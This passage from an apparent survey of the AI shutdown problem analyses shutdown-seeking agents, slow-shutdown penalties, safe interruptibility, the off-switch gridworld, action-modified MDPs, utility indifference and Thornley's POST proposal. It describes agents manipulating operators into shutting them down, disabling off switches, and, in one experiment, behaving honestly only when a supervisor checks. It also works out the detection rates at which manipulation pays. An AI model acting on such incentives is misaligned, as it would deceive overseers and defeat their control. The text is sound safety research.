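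An agent that wants to be off only after a request may still have a reason to provoke one. Suppose a dog gets a treat each time he drops something on command, and likes the treat better than anything he finds on the pavement. He has a reason to pick up more rubbish, even though his preferences after the command are what his owner wants. His incentive to provoke the command depends on how he compares the whole sequence, including the command and the treat, with an ordinary walk. Designers who reward an agent for obeying a shutdown request therefore need to consider how it compares being asked and rewarded with not being asked at all.

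### Failing safely and trying again

Goldstein and Robinson separate two versions of the manipulation objection. Manipulation may harm people, which makes the agent unsafe, or it may lead people to shut the agent down so often that it is not useful. Together, these form a dilemma. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how readily operators shut the agent down. If they do so at the first sign of trouble, the agent rarely needs to do anything serious to be shut down, but it also gets little done. If they wait in order to get more work from it, an agent that can do more damage has a reason to do it.

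They treat manipulation as one case of a general difficulty. An agent that learns to hack could also use hacking to annoy or frighten people into shutting it down. In their view, such cases show how hard it is to build the right barrier, but giving the agent shutdown as its goal lets designers make mistakes safely and try again. For example, an agent asked for cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones so that people turn it off. The designers can then change the next version or its surroundings so that it gains less from disturbing pictures than from cute ones.

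This answer works well for disturbing pictures, because the harm is small and people notice it immediately and can tell why the agent caused it. The answer is weaker when the first failure is serious, because redesigning the agent doesn't undo the damage. It fails if the agent successfully deceives its operators, since they won't know there is anything to fix. Repeated redesign could make this problem worse, because each round removes the manipulation that people noticed and the methods still available to the agent are increasingly those they missed.

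Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection is decisive only if someone shows that no effective barrier is possible. They are open to that possibility, particularly for superintelligent agents, but doubt that anyone could easily show it. They add that designers could use AIs they have already vetted to help build barriers for new ones. But those AIs would also have a shutdown goal, which would give them a reason to offer designs that satisfy the people checking them, whether or not the designs are sound.

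Soares and colleagues put the burden of proof on the designer. They want an agent that never has a reason to manipulate, because a clever enough agent may get around limits that looked solid to its makers. The disagreement is partly about how many failures people can tolerate. Trying again after a barrier fails is a sensible way to learn if the worst result is a wasted week, but if one failure could be a catastrophe, designers need strong grounds for trusting the barrier before they switch the agent on.

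Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only in development, to avoid the safety tax. This would limit who the agents could manipulate. Customers would use AIs with other goals, which would have no reason to trick them into pressing the switch. The shutdown-seeking agents' targets would be developers, who know the agents' goal and can watch for tricks. But developers can also change the barrier, so deceiving one of them may bring an agent closer to shutdown than deceiving a customer would.

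### Slow shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's most specific proposal is a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave. Operators would reduce the agent's computing power until it was almost off, so that it had too little left to keep manipulating people or to speed up its own shutdown. If the agent expects this, it may see misbehaviour as a worse way to get shut down than doing its task.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose being off after T steps is worth 0.95^T to the agent. Honest work takes 20 steps and always leads to shutdown, so it is worth 0.95^20 = 0.358. Manipulation takes 5 steps and works with probability 0.6. If it fails, the agent does the work after all and is off after 25 steps. Manipulation is then worth

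0.6 × 0.95^5 + 0.4 × 0.95^25 = 0.575,

so the agent manipulates. Now suppose that operators who have been manipulated delay the final shutdown by 13 steps. A successful manipulation leads to shutdown after 18 steps, and the value of trying it falls to 0.349. Honest work is now slightly better. A delay of 12 steps would not have been enough.

A shutdown delay as long as the job itself could deter even a perfect manipulator, provided operators always recognised manipulation and kept to the delay. With a delay of 20 steps, an agent that manipulated operators could not be off before step 21, whereas honest work would get it switched off by step 20.

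If the agent expects to get away with some of its successful manipulations, the delay has to be longer:

| Share of successful manipulations that operators detect | Shortest delay that makes honest work better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 steps |
| 80% | 18 steps |
| 60% | 30 steps |
| 50% | 53 steps |
| 40% | no delay is long enough |

If operators detect fewer than about 47% of manipulation attempts, the undetected ones alone make manipulation worthwhile for the agent, even if operators never shut down an agent they catch. An agent that becomes better at manipulating people will probably also become better at concealing it, so detection is likely to get worse as the need for it grows. Operators also have to avoid false accusations, because sometimes delaying shutdown after honest work makes honest work less attractive to the agent.

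The operators must also keep to the delay while harm continues. Before they slow the agent down, it may have started a process that goes on doing damage, or arranged for another system to carry out a threat unless the agent is fully off. The operators would have a strong reason to give in and shut it down immediately. Giving in benefits the agent as much as failing to detect the manipulation. If operators detect 80% of successful manipulations but give in to a third of the ones they detect, the delay has to be 41 steps instead of 18. Announcing a long delay does not help if the agent doubts that the operators would stick to it.

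Slow shutdown also depends on the agent caring about time. If the agent is much more patient, with a discount factor of 0.999, and operators always detect manipulation, a 13-step delay still makes honest work better, but only by about 0.001. If this agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that its operators will break their promise to shut it down after honest work, it prefers to try manipulation first, and the delay has to be 22 steps to deter it. The less patient agent in the first example would still do the work. If the agent doesn't discount at all, no delay can deter it from trying manipulation first, because a failed attempt still leaves it free to do the work and a successful one avoids the risk of a broken promise.

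The agent also has a reason to resist slow shutdown, which delays its goal, even though it has no reason to resist being switched off. It may try to protect its computing power, hide its manipulation or strike a bargain before anyone slows it down. To use slow shutdown as a penalty, operators need control over an agent that no longer cooperates, which is the problem a shutdown goal was meant to remove.

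Choosing how slow the agent should be is difficult in practice. If designers define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power, the slowed agent must use at least that amount, or it will have reached its goal. It must also use too little to manipulate anyone. Designers would need to find a level that meets both conditions, and that level might change when someone makes the agent's software more efficient.

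### An easier way out

Conitzer wants an agent to gain an easier way to shut itself down before it becomes able to manipulate people. He proposes two layers of containment. The agent opens the inner one by solving puzzles about people's thoughts, and these puzzles are meant to provide that easier way.

Conitzer suggests that his shutdown website might also give the AI a way to shut down, because an AI able to manipulate people dangerously could surely get one of them to open a web page. An AI that only has to persuade a user to click on a link doesn't need to threaten anyone. But if users are free to click, some will do so out of curiosity, and the AI will get less work done. If operators tell users not to click, the AI has to persuade them to do it anyway, which starts to require the manipulation the website was meant to replace.

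Puzzles about people's thoughts also don't test for cruder methods. An agent can delete people's files or fill their screens with disturbing pictures without understanding how they think, and its job may already give it the access it needs. A weak agent might therefore be able to provoke its operator into switching it off long before it could solve such a puzzle. During that period, honest work or an open request for shutdown has to be a better option for the agent than provocation.

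Conitzer would also ask the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and tell it that the preferred way is to get out of the inner layer and press the button. Research on AIs that change their surroundings as little as possible could help. He accepts that such instructions are hard to specify precisely. If they take the form of penalties, Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies to them too.

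The agent must also prefer the exit to manipulation, which is hard to ensure in the delay example. If there is no penalty, manipulation beats honest work once its chance of success passes about 16%, well before the agent is reliable at it. Suppose that chance has reached 60% and the designers add a harmless exit that always works. The agent will use the exit first only if the exit takes seven steps or fewer. If the exit takes longer, the agent does better to try manipulation first and keep the exit in reserve. If manipulation always works, the exit must take four steps or fewer.

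Each of these replies answers the objection only if the agent's best route to the off state is harmless at every level of ability it may reach. Honest work or an open request must be the best route for a weak agent and remain so until an easier exit becomes better. The agent compares these routes using its own estimates, so if it underestimates its operators' honesty or overestimates its powers of persuasion, it may manipulate them even when honest work would have got it switched off sooner.

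## Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns nothing from its operator's interventions has no reason to provoke or prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning rules with this property. They studied interruptions, in which an operator temporarily overrides the agent's actions.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its designers consider carrying more important. This happens even though the reward function is correct, because the robot has learned to treat the interruptions as part of its task.

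The designers could switch off learning whenever someone presses the button. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison object that a press may still end the trial early, leaving the robot with less total reward. The robot can then learn from experience that locking a door or disabling the operator leads to longer trials and more reward, even if it doesn't know the button exists. Riedl and Harrison propose moving an interrupted robot into a simulation, where it continues as if it had not been interrupted.

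### What counts as an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The operator's choice of action replaces the agent's, and the world responds as it would have if the agent had chosen that action. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I says when to interrupt. It could be 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or the operator has sent a stop signal, and 0 otherwise.
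- The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits the probability of an interruption and can change over time.
- The interruption policy chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still.

After a history h, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I(h) and otherwise follows its own policy, called the base policy.

θ is not the probability that someone presses the button. It is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed it, so at θ = 0.9 the agent ignores one press in ten. These lapses serve a purpose. If the operator always took over in a certain state, the agent could never try its other actions there and might never learn which is best. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to approach 1 as learning goes on.

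### The definition of safe interruptibility

A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ approaching 1 for which

V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

Here hₜ is the agent's history up to time t, including all its interruptions. V^π is the value of following π from then on without further interruptions, and V\* is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. Interruptions may make the agent's choices worse for a while, but this effect has to disappear over time. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between V\* and V^π, averaged over time, goes to zero.

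This differs from earning as much reward as possible while interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn another 1, unless the operator interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 2 and staying in the first state is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in the second state, trying to earn 1 at every step is worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying.

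An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum forever, so the agent isn't safely interruptible. The policy that ignores interruptions meets the definition but earns less while the operator keeps interrupting.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning updates its estimate to

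Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a″)],

where a″ is the action that the agent really takes next. The part in square brackets is the target, and each update moves the old estimate some of the way towards it.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the immediate reward is 0. In the next state, the action the agent would choose is worth 10 and the one the operator would force is worth 0. The operator interrupts half the time. Q-learning always uses the better action, so its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa's target is 9 without an interruption and 0 with one, which averages 4.5.

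If the agent also has a second route, worth 6, on which nobody can interrupt it, Q-learning still leads it to take the first route, which Q-learning values at 9. Sarsa values the first route at only 4.5, so it leads the agent to take the second. If the second route starts with the agent disabling its switch, an agent trained with Sarsa learns to disable it.

Sarsa needs only a small change to ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, even if the operator is forcing a different one.

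| Learning rule | Next action used in the update | Average target | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 9 | The one with interruptions |
| Sarsa | The one really taken | 4.5 | The one without interruptions |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 9 | The one with interruptions |

The figure for Safe-Sarsa assumes the agent has stopped exploring. If it still took the worse action 5% of the time, its average target would be 8.55, which is also above 6.

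Ignoring interruptions can leave an agent with less reward. The Q-learner in this example takes a route that it estimates to be worth 9 but that yields only 4.5 on average, when a different choice would have yielded 6. It keeps choosing this route however often the operator steps in.

In this framework, even ordinary Sarsa gains nothing by seeking interruptions once it has learned accurate values and stopped exploring. The operator can only force an action that the agent could have taken anyway, so an interruption is never worth more than the agent's own best choice. For an agent to seek interruption, being stopped must give it something it cannot get alone, such as a reward attached to the off state.

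### Why the proofs need the agent to disobey sometimes

The proof for Q-learning is short because interruptions do not affect the update target for a given state and action. The reward and next state depend on the action taken, regardless of who chose it, and the maximum over next actions does not depend on what the operator will do next. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy therefore still works, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also requires a finite model, bounded rewards, a learning rate that falls at a suitable speed and an agent that can get from any state to any other.

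On average, Safe-Sarsa makes the same updates as an uninterrupted Sarsa agent, so it converges to the same values. Ordinary Sarsa converges to values that account for the forced actions. In the two-state example, those values lead it to stay in the state where nobody interrupts it.

Interruptions can still spoil learning by preventing exploration. Suppose the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one it currently rates highest. Orseau and Armstrong show that it explores enough if, after n visits to a state,

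ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. Even if the operator tries to interrupt at every step, the chance that the agent both explores and escapes interruption is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action. If the chance fell as 1/n² instead, the sum would stay below 1.65, and the agent might try an action once or twice and then never again.

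With both constants equal to 1, an agent that has visited a state 100 times ignores 10% of the presses there. After 10,000 visits it ignores 1%. A second schedule depends on the total number of steps t, with θ = 1 − c′/log t, and at c′ = 1 the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration. Under both schedules, the agent ignores the largest share of presses early in training, when it is likely to behave worst, which is awkward for an emergency button. The schedules allow for an operator who wants to interrupt constantly. An operator who interrupts only occasionally leaves the agent more chances to explore, and could probably let θ rise faster.

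Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random for a while. With a suitable schedule for θ, this agent meets the weaker version of the definition. Orseau and Armstrong present it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But the agent plans for environments in which its chosen actions always take place, which is why it does not resist interruptions. The theorem does not cover an agent that takes its off switch into account when planning.

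### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, Leike and colleagues turned the problem into one of their AI Safety Gridworlds. The agent moves through a small warehouse, one cell at a time, towards a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a narrow corridor where it might collide with workers. When it enters one cell of the corridor, there is a 50% chance that it is interrupted and held there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent can instead detour to a button that disables the interruption.

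The agent loses a few points by taking the detour, but an interrupted episode ends with a score of around −100, so an agent that maximises its score presses the button. Leike and colleagues also gave each agent a hidden performance score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, where the detour just wastes steps. They admit this measure is imperfect, because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

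Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms with neural networks for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly using data from that same policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the code recorded. When the agent tries to move left in the interruption cell, the mechanism makes it move up into a wall. The researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up", the action that took place, instead of "left", the action it had proposed.

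If Rainbow had recorded "left", its data would have shown that moving left from that cell often fails to move it, and it would have had a reason to avoid the corridor or press the button. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states more generally that a safety mechanism that replaces an agent's actions changes the transition probabilities of the decision process on which the agent learns. Q-learning therefore ignores interruptions only if it records the correct forced action in the correct state. An engineer who connects an ordinary emergency stop to a Q-learner and logs the commands the agent sent, rather than the forced actions, would lose the guarantee.

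### Decision processes with modified actions

Leike and colleagues attributed their result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and A2C learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this difference isn't the deciding factor. Their model is an MDP with an added rule that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent an operator's override, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, or a damaged motor.

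In an ordinary MDP, several ways of stating what a learning algorithm should achieve all lead to the same best policy. Once something modifies the agent's actions, they lead to different behaviour:

- Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified its actions.
- Virtual Sarsa, which contains the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, converges to that policy too, although it is on-policy.
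- Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action, takes account of future modifications but ignores the effect of its policy on the present one. It may avoid places where a supervisor can override it. In some cases there is no stable policy for it to converge to.
- Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take account of every modification. They may avoid the supervisor and may also shape the policy itself so that the supervisor lets it through.

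Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

They demonstrate the difference with a supervisor who tests a policy in simulation. The agent first chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and has a 10% chance of getting the other. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the real task, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulated task, they earn 0 and 1. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor first runs its policy on the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

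Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each one learned the same policy in every run. The averages below follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
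| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete honestly | Exploit | 2.7 |
| None (what the designers intended) | Real | Complete honestly | Complete honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies got the most reward by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which ignore oversight and so have no reason to hide from it, did worst. Langlois and Everitt argue that they may still be the best choice, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function has a flaw.

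In a version of the off-switch gridworld, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs, however, moved between the two behaviours during training. Virtual Sarsa also became more likely to disable the switch late in training, which the researchers attribute to their use of a fixed learning rate.

In another test, the results were reversed. On the way to its goal, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies learned to avoid the whisky, but those trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa drank it. The latter two algorithms ignore changes to the agent's actions, including those caused by the whisky, so they valued the rest of the journey as if the agent could still walk straight. A learning rule that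 ignores an operator's override also ignores damage that affects the agent's actions in the same way.

Designers can get the right behaviour in both tests by recording the two kinds of event differently. If the agent's records contain the action it proposed after drinking, a Q-learning agent treats the random stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This approach requires the designers to know in advance which disturbances are legitimate interruptions and which are damage.

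All these experiments used tiny environments, and the proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in a small choice problem. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other methods, and they did not work out why.

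### Several agents, and agents with memory

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking would be dangerous. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his controls still work.

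Q-learning does not prevent this if each car observes only its own actions, because the results of an action then depend on whether someone has interrupted the other car. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every agent observes all the actions, or if a signal reports each interruption and the agents discard those steps. Discarding data is generally risky: if designers discarded every step that led to a certain state, the agent would conclude that it could never get there. The method works in their model because interruptions are connected to the outcome only through the actions that take place.

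*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an override ends, using a simulated drone that has to reach its destination without hitting other aircraft. The drone's sensors give incomplete information, so its policy keeps a memory of what it has observed. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, the memory continues to update, but on a flight path the policy did not choose. The researchers found that the memory then held less usable information about the task, and the drone was more likely to collide once the policy regained control.

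Of three designs that tell the policy about the interruption, the best reduced collisions after an interruption by 74% compared with the standard policy, and did no worse when nobody interrupted. Colliding after an interruption is a different failure from learning to avoid the switch. Q-learning's guarantee assumes that the agent can see the full state of the world, so that nothing in its past matters once it is back in control. An agent with a memory may need to know about interruptions to recover from them, and that knowledge could also help it predict them. Whether it then learns to avoid them depends on its learning rule.

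Studies of language models use "interruptible" in another sense. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether agents that carry out tasks on websites can adapt when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request, and finds that even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models interrupted while reasoning sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. A model could pass both tests and still have learned to avoid interruptions.

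### When the operator's switch is permanent

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require that the agent can get from any state to any other. An absorbing off state breaks this condition.

In the worked update, suppose that the operator's switch sends the agent to an off state worth 0 instead of forcing an action. Half the time the agent arrives in a state whose best action is worth 10, and half the time it is off. Q-learning's average target is now 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5, the same as Sarsa's. It therefore takes the route worth 6, even if that means disabling the switch. Q-learning ignores the operator's changes to its actions but still accounts for changes to its state, so it treats a permanent shutdown that it can predict like any other outcome. Its behaviour then depends on the value of the off state, as the assistant's did in the opening example.

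Rainbow ignored interruptions in the gridworld even though they last until the end of the episode, which seems to contradict this. It could do so because an interrupted agent is in the same cell as one that is free to move on, and in half the episodes the agent does move on. Rainbow can therefore learn the value of leaving the cell and use it even for episodes in which it is stuck. A real machine that has been switched off permanently provides no such data.

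An agent that plans ahead may not ignore even temporary overrides. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses decision processes with modified actions as causal models, notes that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore what it knows about the override mechanism. Q-learning ignores the mechanism because of how its update works. A developer who replaces Q-learning with a method that earns more reward under interruptions may remove this indifference to interruptions without noticing.

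An agent that ignores interruptions also has no reason to keep its switch working, or to repair or report a broken one. In the gridworld, Rainbow stays away from the button because reaching it takes extra steps. If the button lay on the shortest path to the goal, an agent that ignored interruptions would step on it and disable its switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more strictly, requiring that the agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it. It advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Such protection would still be useful for an agent that has learned to ignore interruptions, since it could damage an exposed switch by accident.

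A safely interruptible agent also doesn't learn from interruptions that it did something wrong. If a robot's reward function favours a route towards a cliff edge, the robot keeps taking that route however often an operator pulls it back, and falls once the operator stops watching. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. If it isn't, operators have to correct it separately or penalise the agent for interventions, as Pronovost and colleagues do with emergency stops.

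Some interruptions should affect what an agent does. If operators stop a warehouse robot for an hour at two every morning, the robot should not be holding a heavy load over an aisle when they do. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it might start lifting the load at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to prepare for a scheduled interruption without resisting it, and say that this may need a completely different solution.

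## Preferences that are neutral about the switch

An agent that scores shutdown as success has a reason to bring it about. Two rival designs try to give the agent nothing to gain from causing or preventing shutdown. Utility indifference sets the score for being off equal to the score the agent expects from staying on. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run.

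### The compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that wants to survive must first neutralize the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion, it would probably leave both alone, since securing the detonator would only complicate its plan. Designers can't set that value by hand without knowing how much the AI values rebellion, so Armstrong proposes calculating it from the AI's own utility function.

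Soares and colleagues apply a variation of this method to their three-step model of the shutdown button. They start with two utility functions. U_N, the normal one, rewards the agent's ordinary work, and U_S rewards shutting down. The agent's actual utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where a is the agent's first action and f(a) is the compensating term:

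f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E stands for expected value. The first part of the term gives the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts what it expects to earn by shutting down.

To see the effect, write N and S for these two expected values and p for the probability of a press, all given the action a. Then

E[U | a] = (1 − p)N + p(S + f(a)) = (1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

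The probability p has dropped out, so the agent ranks its actions by N alone and will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then f(a) is a constant and the agent can improve its score only by doing what U_S rewards.

In the following illustration, the agent can spend some of its normal utility on preventing or causing a press:

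| Action | Chance of a press | Normal utility if nobody presses | Expected score if off is worth 0 | Expected score if off is worth 15 | Expected score with the compensating term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 2% | 9.5 | **9.31** | 9.61 | 9.5 |
| Leave the button alone | 10% | 10 | 9 | 10.5 | **10** |
| Cause | 50% | 8 | 4 | **11.5** | 8 |

A fixed score for being off can also produce the right choice, but only while the agent's prospects stay roughly the same. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery gains a reason to prevent it, while one whose prospects get worse gains a reason to cause it. The score therefore has to change with the agent's situation. Over a longer run, it needs a value for every history the agent might have had, and designers may not know these values when they build the agent.

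Goldstein and Robinson compare their proposal with utility indifference. A shutdown goal doesn't need to balance the agent's preferences, since the agent is supposed to prefer being off. Utility indifference needs an accurate balance, although small errors do limited damage. If the balancing term is wrong by an amount e, the expected score becomes N + pe, where N is normal utility and p is the chance of a press. If e is −1, the agent gives up at most 0.08 of normal utility to cut the chance of a press from 10% to 2%. If e is +1, it gives up at most 0.9 to raise the chance from 10% to 100%. An error that makes no difference to a weak agent can therefore matter for one that can easily control its operators.

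### Planning as if nobody will press

Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes that nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery.

Suppose machinery that ignores the shutdown button has a normal utility of 10, and machinery that stops safely has 9.99 because its software takes slightly longer to write. If somebody presses the button, U_S is −1,000 for machinery that keeps running and 0 for machinery that stops. The compensating term for the unsafe software is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which brings the agent's score after a press back to 10. The safe software scores 9.99 with or without a press. The agent therefore writes the unsafe software, no matter how likely a press is or how large the penalty.

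The agent would also build other agents that ignore the button if those agents were even slightly more productive. It would make no effort to repair a broken button, and would take a working one apart if the parts were useful. Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to fix because it follows from the requirement that the agent act just like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button. They mention a later version of Armstrong's method that avoids the failure, but it still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Designers also cannot tell the agent to put preserving the button above everything else, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

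### Pressing the button after bad news

Soares and colleagues found a case in which the agent has a reason to cause a press, although the derivation seems to rule this out. In their example, somebody tosses a coin, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The compensating term gives the agent the same amount after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds it.

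This does not contradict the derivation, which shows only that the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. The arm also changes which outcomes come with a press, and it raises N by pairing the bad ones with a press. For the same reason, the agent would turn down a guaranteed 50 for a 1% chance of 100 if it could arrange to be shut down whenever it lost. An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers press the button for it. Conversely, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change how they react.

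Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, because the agent treats a press that follows bad news as if the press had prevented the bad news. They suggest that reasoning differently about what would have happened without a press might solve the problem.

Armstrong's original definition partly achieves this, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the event that triggers shutdown. If the coin lands before the press, the agent gets 10 after heads and 0 after tails whether or not the press happens, so the arm gains it nothing. But if the arm is certain to work, nobody can calculate the term after tails, because it depends on what would happen without a press, and the probability of no press is zero. Armstrong recognised this problem and preferred to tie shutdown to an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. The probability of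 an operator's decision isn't fixed, because it depends on what the agent does.

Someone also has to sort possible worlds by their histories. Armstrong thinks people are unlikely to manage this, and that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous. He adds that an AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the correction but might undermine it, for example by valuing rebellion more in worlds where the triggering event never happens.

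### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Utility indifference makes being on and being off equally good. Thornley's alternative is an agent that does not compare them. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up an agent's run, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if

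- it lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths;
- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

Preference here is defined by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips lacks a preference between a short run that produces 5 and a long run that produces 8. If this were an ordinary agent, a ninth paperclip in the long run would make it prefer the long run. An agent that satisfies POST still lacks a preference if the long run produces 9 paperclips or 9,000, even though it prefers 9 to 8 when the runs are equally long. No single utility scale can represent this, because if the short run had the same utility as the long runs that produce 8 and 9, those two long runs would have the same utility as each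 other. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that the theorems predicting that agents will try to prevent or cause shutdown, including Thornley's, all assume complete preferences.

Outside simple test environments, an agent can rarely determine exactly how long it will run. Each of its actions leaves several lengths possible and changes only their probabilities, so an agent that picks between lengths at random need not resist shutdown half the time. For such choices, Thornley derives a further condition, Neutrality, from POST and some other assumptions. If two options leave the same lengths possible, and one is better for at least one length and no worse for any other, the agent reliably chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

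A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes an example in which an AI drafts a speech for a mayor and can spend time on making a late shutdown more likely:

| Option | Chance of shutdown after 60,000 steps | Chance of shutdown after 110,000 steps | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the probabilities alone | 60% | 40% | 4 | 9 | 6 |
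| Change them | 30% | 70% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the probabilities, but a neutral agent leaves them alone because doing so gives it a higher score for each length (4 rather than 3, and 9 rather than 8). For the same reason, a neutral agent would not accept a lower score for each length in order to be shut down sooner.

Cullen and colleagues describe a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for the possible run lengths without weighting them by probability. In the example, it compares 4 + 9 with 3 + 8. It acts as if it were certain it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it does not assume that this chance is zero. Short runs still count, so the agent has a reason to be ready to stop if stopping badly would spoil such a run.

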